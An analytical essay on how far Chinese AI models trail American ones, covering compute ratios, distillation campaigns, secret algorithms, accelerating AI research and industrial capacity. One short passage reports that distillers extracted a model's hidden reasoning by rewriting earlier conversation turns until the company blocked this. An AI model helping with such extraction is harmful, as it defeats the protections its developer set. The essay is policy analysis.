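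Benchmarks can also understate the gap, because a leader that already answers nearly every question correctly can't pull further ahead on that test however much it improves, while the follower can still catch up. SemiAnalysis normalised scores on sets of tests from different periods. On a set suited to the GPT-4o generation of models, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But by then OpenAI had released o1, a reasoning model that was much better at hard mathematics.

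### Why the measured lag is shorter than the formula's

At a compute ratio of 7 to 1, the formula gives a lag of ten months, which is close to the lag on private benchmarks and a little above Wang's range. Public measures give only two to six months. Some of the difference comes from easier tests, and some from the chips that Chinese companies rent or smuggle, which many estimates of the ratio leave out.

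Help from American models probably explains much of the rest. Chinese developers can train on those models' answers, which is called distillation, and can copy methods that others have shown to work. Epoch AI doubts that distillation and copying together make up for having a tenth of the compute, but guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows the gap several-fold. If distillation makes Chinese compute three times as effective, a 7 to 1 gap becomes 2.3 to 1. The formula then gives a lag of a little over four months, almost exactly what the Epoch Capabilities Index shows. The match is encouraging but proves little, because nobody knows how much compute distillation really saves.

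Public tests can also make the American lead look shorter than it is, because they leave out models that companies have not released. If an American company finishes a model four months before releasing it and a Chinese company waits one month, the true gap is three months longer than the gap between their release dates. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, so anyone with access to it was further ahead than a comparison of public models would suggest.

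*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides China's capabilities into those it builds with its own compute, talent and data and those it gets from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, spying and the use of American models as research assistants. If American companies slowed down or cut off access, much of the second group would shrink. China's lag behind a moving frontier could then grow from four months toward the formula's ten. If the frontier stopped moving, China would still catch up, but more slowly than its recent record suggests.

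Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, as saying that the gap may be widening. In April, Epoch itself expected the gap to narrow little over the next two or three years, and was much less sure about what would happen after that. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks Chinese models could trail by up to nine months as Washington tightens export controls and American companies crack down on distillation.

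### Will superintelligence arrive before the factories?

Chip factories that China starts building now are unlikely to help much before 2029, so the compute ratio that matters depends largely on when superintelligence arrives. Wang thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade, and possibly far longer, to come close to competing with the best American ones. That would be too late if superintelligence arrives in 2030, but perhaps not if it arrives in 2041.

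The table applies the formula to Rhodium Group's forecasts of the compute ratio. It uses the same growth rates as before and leaves out any help from American models.

| If superintelligence arrives in... | China's chips would come from | US compute relative to China's | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Existing factories, purchases, rentals and smuggling | 6 to 1, or 12 to 1 under strict controls | 9 to 13 months |
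| 2030 | The same, plus the first factories started now | Between 3 to 1 and 17 to 1 | 6 to 15 months |
| 2041 | Several new generations of factories | No reliable forecast | Perhaps none |

Forecasts of that date have moved quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported only slight changes.

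By November the same forecasters expected much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would choose for research over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

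If they are right, China has to compete with roughly the chips it can get now. But this group has overestimated the pace of progress before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in their best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the typical respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The researchers answered before most of the recent progress, so that date is probably too late, but it shows how much opinions differ. A new chip factory would help China compete only if superintelligence takes longer than Lifland and colleagues expect.

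### What a lag means when research speeds up

Suppose an American company is seven months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to triple the pace of its research. Seven months later, a Chinese company reaches the same point and speeds up just as much. By then, the American company has made as much progress as it would have made in 21 months at the old pace. The Chinese company stays seven months behind from then on, but being seven months behind now means missing three times as much progress.

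If the Chinese company could not speed up at all, it would fall behind in months as well. After a year, the American company would have made 36 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the Chinese company 12. That 24-month difference, added to the original seven-month gap, would put the Chinese company 31 months behind. Ord (2026) argues more generally in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes all.

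#### Evidence that it has begun

The strongest evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. They examined internal results for released and unreleased models, reviewed data on compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

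Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that rate, a seven-month lead equals about 12 months of progress at the old pace. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic had told investors only that it might do so imminently. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

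The estimate is less solid than the headline suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to withhold details that could help other developers, but the redactions mean outsiders can't check the result. A lot of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, which much research doesn't have.

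More code does not necessarily mean more progress, either. A commenter on an essay by the researcher Thomas Kwa reports that AI lets his team test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before. Another commenter points out that if coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the researcher can finish at most twice as many projects, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. For a larger gain, AI would also have to speed up choosing experiments and interpreting results.

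Google DeepMind has made two statements that seem to conflict. In October 2026, Decrypt reported, the company said that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Yet in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both could be true if AI mainly kept progress going as improvements became harder to find. Or Kavukcuoglu may have been trying to impress customers. The October statement deserves more weight because it is supported by figures, though it describes only one company.

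#### What might limit it

In the most explosive models of recursive self-improvement, AI capability reaches infinity on a particular date. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The faster computers let them work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period.

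Ord objects that AI improves in separate rounds, each of which takes time, because developers have to design, train and test a model before it can help build the next one. He proves that capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the length of a round shrinks toward zero quickly enough, however large the improvement in each round. If no round in Solomonoff's example could be shorter than three months, the first four doublings would take 45 months and each later one would take three months, so capability would grow extremely fast but never become infinite.

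Ord stresses that this does not make the process harmless. Research at ten times the normal pace would produce a decade of progress every year. He thinks one likely course is for growth to speed up until rounds can't get any shorter, continue at that rate for a while and then level off near some ceiling. If both countries' AI approached the same ceiling, a country seven months behind would get there about seven months later, and its disadvantage would shrink again. The danger to China would be greatest during the period of fast growth, and would last only if the United States used that period to gain something permanent. Ord leaves open whether every intelligence explosion would end at the same level.

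Compute might also be a limit, because automated AI researchers and the experiments that test their ideas both run on chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that automated research depends on inference compute, meaning the chips that run finished models rather than train new ones. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that gains over a few generations of AI do not guarantee lasting acceleration, which also depends on time and resources.

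Economists often describe this with an equation that Ord discusses:

rate of improvement = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms, C is the compute that runs AI researchers, and δ sets the general pace. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is higher the faster new ideas become harder to find. If C stays fixed, growth in this model becomes explosive only if λ is greater than β.

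A shortage of compute would slow China more than it would slow the United States. If λ is 0.5 (again only for illustration), a country with a tenth of the compute and equally good algorithms would improve them about a third as fast. A Chinese company would then fail to match the American speed-up even after its models became just as capable, so its lag would grow. If extra AI researchers mostly duplicated each other's work, λ would be lower and China's shortage would matter less. Nobody can yet say which is closer to the truth, because researchers have no agreed way to measure what share of AI research is done by AI.

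### Can the United States lock in a lead of one to two years?

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) claims that it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. That would require Washington to stop chip smuggling and overseas chip rentals, tighten the rules on chipmaking equipment and help American companies block distillation. Anthropic describes two futures. In the one it wants, China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and the United States uses its lead to set global rules and bargain with Beijing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing gains the advantage by putting them to use faster in its economy and armed forces.

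The formula makes the lower end of the claim look plausible. Anthropic cites an estimate that strict controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China, close to Rhodium Group's 12 to 1 for 2027. Either ratio implies a lag of 12 or 13 months, as long as Chinese companies get no help from American models. If that help still made their compute three times as effective, a 12 to 1 advantage would imply a lag of only about seven months. Anthropic's claim therefore depends almost as much on stopping distillation as on keeping chips from China.

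A 24-month lead is much harder to justify. At the same growth rates, the US would need about 98 times China's effective compute. Even if it had 17 times China's compute, Rhodium Group's most unequal forecast for 2030, its algorithms would have to be nearly six times as efficient. Anthropic expects a compute lead to produce such an advantage in algorithms, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and more AI researchers. That could happen, but the measured lags don't show it so far.

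"Lock in" is also too strong, because the lead could shrink. If China's chip industry does well, Rhodium Group expects a US compute advantage of only 5 to 1 in 2030 even under strict controls, which would cut the lag to eight months. Faster research could also shorten it. If algorithms began to improve ninefold a year instead of threefold in both countries, a 12 to 1 advantage would give the United States a lead of under nine months, though each month would bring more progress. To keep a lead of a year or more, the United States would have to speed up its research while China did not.

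Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict, it sells the models whose answers they train on, and it asks Washington to promote exports of American AI. It also wants to persuade governments that very powerful AI will arrive by 2028, which makes its products look more valuable and its policies more urgent. Its reasoning may still be right, and Epoch AI, which does not sell AI models, also thinks China will struggle to narrow the gap in the next two or three years. But Epoch AI is unsure what will happen after that. Anthropic also describes only two futures and leaves out one that Beijing may well be hoping for, in which strict controls hold China back until about 2030 but superintelligence arrives only after China's own factories have caught up.

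## What secret algorithms add to a lead

The estimates of China's lag above assume that companies in both countries know the same methods. That is roughly true today, because good ideas in AI rarely stay with one company for long. But if an American company found a much better way to train models and kept it secret, China could fall further behind even if it had just as many chips as before.

### Recipes and finished models

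An algorithmic secret is a method that gives its owner an advantage and that rivals do not know, such as a better way to arrange the parts of a model, prepare its data or reward its answers. Model weights, by contrast, are the billions of numbers that a training run produces. A thief who copies them and has enough chips can run the finished model at once, but that model falls out of date within months. A thief can use a stolen method in every model they build afterwards, though each one needs its own training run.

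Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that American companies should protect their methods even more urgently than their weights. He thought that a stolen copy of GPT-4 would not have helped China much, but that the companies were already developing the methods AGI would need. Methods also leak more easily, since a researcher can explain a key idea in one conversation. The distinction matters less once a model can do AI research by itself, because a country that stole the model could use it to find new methods. Aschenbrenner fears this theft more than any other.

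The best-known recent secret is the method behind o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI announced in September 2024. Earlier models mostly answered immediately. OpenAI trained o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, by rewarding it for reasoning that led to correct answers. The company described the general idea but kept the details private and hid the model's full reasoning from users. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned similarly, and published a description of how it had trained the model. Several other companies followed within months, according to Epoch AI, sometimes with several times less training compute. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before it announced o1, so its real head start was longer than four months.

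### Three ways to do more with fewer chips

According to Epoch AI, a company with little compute can use it more efficiently by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, or using the leader's models, for example by training on their answers.

A company that is behind can get ahead only by inventing something new. Copying a method gives it something the leader already has, and the leader keeps working in the meantime. Training on a stronger model's answers mostly teaches the weaker model to do what the stronger one can already do. Both approaches still help a company that hopes to overtake later, because they narrow the gap, which means a smaller invention is enough to pass the leader.

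The gap narrows only if a method helps the company with fewer chips more than it helps the leader. If both become three times as efficient, a tenfold gap in effective compute is still tenfold. A shortage of chips does encourage companies to use them more efficiently, and trying a risky idea takes less compute in a small training run than in a huge one. DeepSeek developed two widely admired methods this way. MLA compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already read. GRPO compares several of a model's attempts at the same problem with their average, so there is no need to train a second model to judge them.

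But OpenAI and Google, which have far more compute, developed reasoning models and most of the other big ideas behind today's systems. Such companies can also pay for talent. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. It therefore expects companies with more compute to invent faster, if anything.

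### How ideas get out

Until a few years ago, AI companies published most of what they found. The leading American ones have largely stopped, while DeepSeek and other Chinese companies still publish a good deal. Anyone can read a paper the day it appears, but a company usually has to train a new model to use the idea, which might take three months.

People who change jobs also bring details that papers leave out, such as which ideas failed. Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese company could offer $100 million to someone who knew all of an American company's secrets. But more talent moves from China to the US than the reverse, since most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there.

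A product can reveal a lot to rivals even if its maker explains nothing, because they learn that it is possible and worth spending money on. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

Spies could in principle be faster than any of this. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Aschenbrenner dates the theft to 2022 and 2023, so the public heard about it a year or more late. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many thefts have gone unnoticed.

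| Channel | What a rival gets | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | The method, though often without the details | The same day, plus a new training run |
| Staff who change jobs | Details, including what didn't work | As soon as they start work |
| Open weights | A working model and its design, but not the training data | The same day |
| Inference from a product | Proof that something works, and some hints | Four months for o1, seven for AlphaFold 2 |
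| Espionage | Possibly everything | Unknown, but potentially days |
| Distillation | The model's abilities more than the method behind them | A few months after the model goes on sale |

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation has caused the biggest argument. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported large attempts to copy their models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese companies and its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

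In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's other name) of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development work, and advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful.

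The advisory is much better evidence that distillation happened than that Chinese companies depend on it, because a long list of copied models doesn't show how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation. The dates for DeepSeek are also odd. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 it distilled a dozen American models to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek did release later versions of R1 and V3, which may explain some of the mismatch. The original R1 appeared in January 2025, before most of the models on the list existed. An older accusation fits R1's timing better. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI.

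#### China's defense

Chinese officials do not deny that their companies distill. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials called it a standard technique, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific. After the September advisory, the commerce ministry called distillation "a neutral technical means" that American companies use too. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

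The ministry is right that Americans use distillation too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites Thinking Machines, an American company that trained its own model partly on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had given Kimi's weights away, so Thinking Machines needed no fake accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models on terms that restrict using the answers to build competing models. Distillation itself is legal, and the stronger American complaint is about deception and broken contracts.

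#### The crackdown

AI companies have so far done more about distillation than the US government. As of mid-October, Washington had not blacklisted any Chinese developer for it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). That month Anthropic stopped users from rewriting earlier parts of a conversation, a practice that had helped distillers extract Claude's reasoning.

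By late November the safeguards seemed to be working. Z.AI missed that month's planned release of its next big model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the project partly blamed better defenses against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), though large projects run late for many reasons. The new American rule on overseas data centers could delay the model into 2027, but it came too late to explain much of the November delay.

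Moonshot also slowed down. It then switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). American companies can therefore stop distillation only if they all defend their best models about equally well. Moonshot is more exposed to the new chip rule because it trains on rented computers abroad. If it lost access to all of them, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more.

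### How much of China's progress distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, AsiaOne reports. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese companies publish genuine innovations. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also rejects the idea that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without access to American models.

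Some companies probably depend on distillation much more than others. Of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and Moonshot for 3.4 million. DeepSeek's share was so small that Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next model. By September, Anthropic had tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, which may have been copying more or may just have been detected more often.

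Distillation seems to transfer skill at a narrow kind of problem much more easily than broad knowledge. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller "student" models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI compares the results on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. R1 scored 97 percent on MATH and 72 percent on GPQA. A student almost as large as the part of R1 that is active at any one time scored 94 and 62 percent. The smallest student, about a twenty-fifth of that size, still scored 84 percent on MATH but only 34 percent on GPQA, where guessing would score about 25 percent.

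Distillation does not take much data, either. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Even 100 billion is under 1 percent of the tokens DeepSeek used to train V3, so distillation can improve the last stages of training but cannot replace the rest. A company still needs the chips to train a large model and then train it further on problems by trial and error.

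Epoch's guess of a several-fold gain in efficiency still seems the most reasonable available, and even a threefold gain would be worth about six months. That is a lot when China trails by only a few months on public tests. So the American official may be right that the gap would be much wider without distillation, and Chan may also be right that China would keep making progress.

The greater worry, according to CNAS (2026), is that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of distilled models just as AI is starting to speed up AI research. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If so, distillation could give a Chinese company a model good enough to do useful research, and later American safeguards would not take it away.

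### Can secrets replace compute?

In 2024, Aschenbrenner compared the advantage of American methods to having a cluster of chips up to a hundred times bigger, assuming the methods stayed secret. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they did, and considered leaks the most likely way for China to stay competitive. China has since stayed within months of the US, which fits his warning about leaks. But the most important method to spread since then, the one behind o1, seems to have spread because rivals saw the product and worked out how to build their own.

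A secret algorithm multiplies the compute a company has, so a company with few chips gains less from it in absolute terms. Some methods also save a larger share of compute in bigger training runs. Epoch AI gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Suppose a method doubles efficiency in a Chinese training run and triples it in an American run seven times as big. Even though both countries know the method, the American advantage in effective compute grows from 7 times to 10.5 times. A leak of such a method therefore helps China less than it would seem to.

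Finding new methods takes compute too. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and even MiniMax and Zhipu spend far more on them than on their final training runs. A company with a seventh of the compute can test a seventh as many ideas at the same scale, or the same number at a seventh of the scale. Small tests can mislead, because an idea that looks mediocre in a small model may be excellent in a large one. Anthropic goes further and calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Epoch AI holds a similar view.

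Both arguments make it less likely that a small company will have a big idea, though they don't rule it out. They also mean that a larger company that learns the idea will often get more out of it.

#### DeepSeek as a test

DeepSeek is the best evidence for the other side. The company said that training V3, the model it built R1 on, cost $5.6 million. When R1 came out in January 2025, many investors concluded that American companies were wasting their money on chips, and Nvidia's share price fell sharply.

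The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not the research and failed experiments before it. The NSA, CISA and FBI add that it leaves out the value of data taken from American models. Compute is a better measure than money. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵, although it calls the second figure speculative. If both are right, DeepSeek trained a similar model with about a tenth of the compute.

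Part of that came from starting later. DeepSeek finished V3 about seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model on which OpenAI probably built o1. If methods become three times as efficient each year, seven months of progress would roughly halve the compute needed. The remaining factor of five must come from DeepSeek's own inventions, help from American models, R1's somewhat lower quality and errors in the estimates. Astral Codex Ten is more sceptical and attributes most claims that Chinese models are unusually efficient to mistakes in counting chips.

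Chinese companies next built much bigger models, which also suggests that efficiency was not enough. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Z.AI's delayed model has about 3 trillion. Anthropic notes that DeepSeek reportedly trained its latest model on American chips it was not supposed to have. Companies would not go to such trouble to get chips if they could replace them with clever methods.

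Chinese developers are still looking for ways to use less compute. On November 23 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters, The Business Times reports. But Chinese developers have usually published such methods, and American companies can then use them on far more chips. In the nearly two years since R1, no Chinese company has turned its efficiency into an overall lead.

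### A lead without leaks

If no ideas passed between the US and China, Chinese companies would have to invent everything themselves. Suppose that American companies tripled the efficiency of their methods each year and Chinese companies only doubled theirs, while chips in both countries grew 3.3 times a year. With a compute ratio of 7 to 1 and equally good methods at the start, China would begin 12 months behind instead of 10. After three years it would be 20 months behind, even with the same compute ratio.

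A single large breakthrough that American companies keep secret works differently. The next table shows how long China would need to match what those companies could do on the day they first used it. The table again starts from a 7 to 1 ratio and assumes that both countries keep sharing everything else.

| Efficiency gain from the secret | China never learns it | China can use it after 15 months | China can use it after 7 months |
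|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 16 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| 10 times | 22 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| 100 times | 34 months | 15 months | 10 months |

The last column is surprising because a secret that China can use after seven months adds nothing to the lag, however powerful it is. China needs ten months to make up for its shortage of chips even if it knows the secret from the start. A secret lengthens the American lead only if it lasts longer than the delay that the chip shortage would have caused anyway. DeepSeek matched o1's method in about four months and the academics came close to AlphaFold 2 in seven, so neither secret would have lengthened the lead.

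The United States could still do a lot in those seven months, especially if the secret sped up its research. A steady stream of secrets would add more to the lead than a single one. If every American method took seven months to reach China, China would lag by 13 to 14 months.

### What Beijing can't see

Chips are fairly easy to count because data centers show up in satellite photographs and Nvidia reports its sales. A new algorithm leaves no such trace, so Beijing could estimate the American advantage in compute quite well and still be badly wrong about the lead. In the example above, a lag of 10 months and a lag of 34 months would look the same from outside until someone released a product or acted on what they had.

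Silence also reassures Beijing less when American companies are good at keeping secrets. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an American company has made a large breakthrough, and then hears nothing for a year. If a breakthrough would have become known 80 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 2 percent. If it would have become known only 20 percent of the time, the chance is still about 8 percent. Better secrecy will therefore worry Beijing more, even in years when the companies have no important secret to keep.

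Beijing can plan for the most likely case or the worst case, and both are risky. If it plans for the most likely case, it may not discover the breakthrough that matters until it is too late to respond. If it plans for the worst case, it will spend heavily on a danger that probably does not exist, and Washington may take the preparations as a sign that China is racing or getting ready to attack. A policy of sabotaging a rival's project once it gets too far has the same weakness, because it depends on knowing how far the project has got.

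A secret Chinese algorithm would put Washington in the same position. If it made Chinese training seven times as efficient, it would cancel a 7 to 1 US advantage in chips, and American officials could not detect it by counting chips. So far China has been easier to assess than the United States because its companies publish many of their models. That may be changing, since Anthropic observed in May that Chinese companies seemed to be keeping their best models private.

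#### Why a breakthrough would be hard to hide

Big secrets may not last long enough to cause this problem. According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people at American AI companies had access to the most important methods in 2024, with almost no background checks. Many of them know people at rival companies, and some will move there. Companies in both countries also work on the same problems, so a second team may find the same method without any leak. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on chips also has to earn money from its discoveries. Once it sells a better model, rivals know that something has changed and can start collecting the new model's answers.

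Spying might even make the situation less dangerous. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumes that China already downloads the American companies' research and code every night. If that were true, Beijing would have the companies' methods and know how far behind it was, and would have less reason to plan for an American breakthrough that hadn't happened.

But some companies keep valuable secrets for years. Employees of trading firms could give away their employer's advantage in an hour's conversation, but they mostly don't. Aschenbrenner thinks that only dozens of people at an AI company need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail, few enough to vet and watch. That number could fall as AI systems take over the research. A company can monitor everything those systems write, and they can't leave for a competitor. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion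 might also care less about selling its best model than about using it to build the next one. It could then hold back a release that would have revealed to Beijing what was happening.

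## Whether China's industrial capacity makes up for trailing in AI

Most ways of turning an AI lead into power over China require building things, such as satellites that can find its missiles or an economy that outgrows China's. China has more factories, power stations and factory workers than the United States. If power comes mainly from what AI builds, China could trail in AI and still end up the stronger country. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could "lose the race to AGI, but win the race to industrial dominance" in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*.

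### What each country has to build with

Chinese manufacturers added $4.66 trillion of value in 2023, according to CSIS's *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might*. That was 28 percent of the world total, and more than the United States, Japan and Germany combined. World Bank data in IntelliNews' *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* put the American share at about 17 percent, down from about a quarter in the early 2000s, when China's was 6 percent. ITIF's *New study finds US share of global manufacturing fall to 11 percent* (2025) reports a United Nations forecast that the American share will fall to 11 percent by 2030. If it does and China only keeps its present share, Chinese manufacturing will be about two and a half times as large as American manufacturing.

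Value added is measured in money, and Chinese goods are often cheaper than similar American ones, so China's advantage in the number of goods it makes is probably bigger than these figures suggest. Electricity use is a better guide to physical activity. The energy research group Ember publishes the totals in its *Global Electricity Review 2026*, and Switchgear Magazine reports that China used 10,573 terawatt-hours in 2025 and the United States used 4,536.

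| | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing value added | 28% | 17% | 1.6 |
| Electricity use in 2025 (terawatt-hours) | 10,573 | 4,536 | 2.3 |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 | 9.2 |

China's electricity use grew by about 500 terawatt-hours in 2025, roughly as much as Germany generates in a year. A Chinese energy official expects it to grow by around 600 terawatt-hours a year until 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026). At that pace, it would take China seven and a half years to add as much electricity use as the United States has in total. China also seems to have power to spare. Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026) reports that generating capacity rose by 10.8 percent in a year while the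 average plant ran for fewer hours. The drop in hours is probably due in part to the growing share of solar and wind, which can't run all day.

China installed 59 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, up from 54 percent in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China's lead is even wider in shipbuilding and drones, two industries that matter in a war. Chinese shipyards build more than half of the world's commercial ships by tonnage, while American yards build well under 1 percent. DJI, a Shenzhen company, makes most of the world's consumer drones.

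### From better software to more machines

Suppose that an army needs three years to get a new drone: 12 months to design it, 18 to equip a factory and 6 to test the result. AI cuts the design work to one month. It also plans the factory better and spots faults sooner, which brings the other two stages down to 15 and 4 months. The army now waits 20 months instead of 36. Design became twelve times as fast, but the whole project did not even become twice as fast. (These figures are only for illustration.)

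The remaining delays are mostly physical. If a toolmaker has a long waiting list, a better drawing won't get the customer's order delivered sooner. Testing a motor for 10,000 hours takes about 14 months. Engineers can shorten the test by running many motors at once under harsher conditions, and an AI could choose those conditions well, but somebody still has to build the motors.

Davidson and MacAskill expect physical production to speed up in three phases. At first AI directs human workers. Later, robots build more robots and factories without human help. Eventually machines may assemble products atom by atom.

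While AI still needs people to do physical work, China has far more factory workers than the United States. The Robot Report gives China 166 robots for every 10,000 factory workers, and IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts the number of robots at about 2 million. Together these figures imply about 120 million factory workers, roughly ten times as many as in the United States. Good instructions from AI might help inexperienced Americans more than experienced Chinese workers, who already know much of what the AI would tell them, but they would have to help a great deal to make up for a tenfold difference in numbers.

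#### The industrial explosion

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow once robots can build robots. Doubling the number of factories today would achieve little, because nobody would be free to work in them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make robot workers, a country could put most of its output into expansion.

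With a single product, the fastest possible growth rate would be

g = (1 − a) / k − δ,

where a is the value of materials and energy that each dollar of output uses up, k is the value of the machines, robots and buildings needed to produce a dollar of output a year, and δ is the share of that equipment that wears out annually. If a is 0.5, k is 0.6 and δ is 0.1 (again only for illustration), g is 0.73, and output doubles in a little over 11 months.

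Binder does the same kind of calculation for 402 American industries, using government tables of what each industry bought from the others in 2017. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Allowing for construction time, doubling would still take well under two years. If people consumed half the output, it would take 20 months. He assumes no new inventions, so superintelligence could make growth faster. Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling times as short as a week.

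The first doubling would be much slower, because few robots exist that could do this work and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors bid for the same machines and construction workers.

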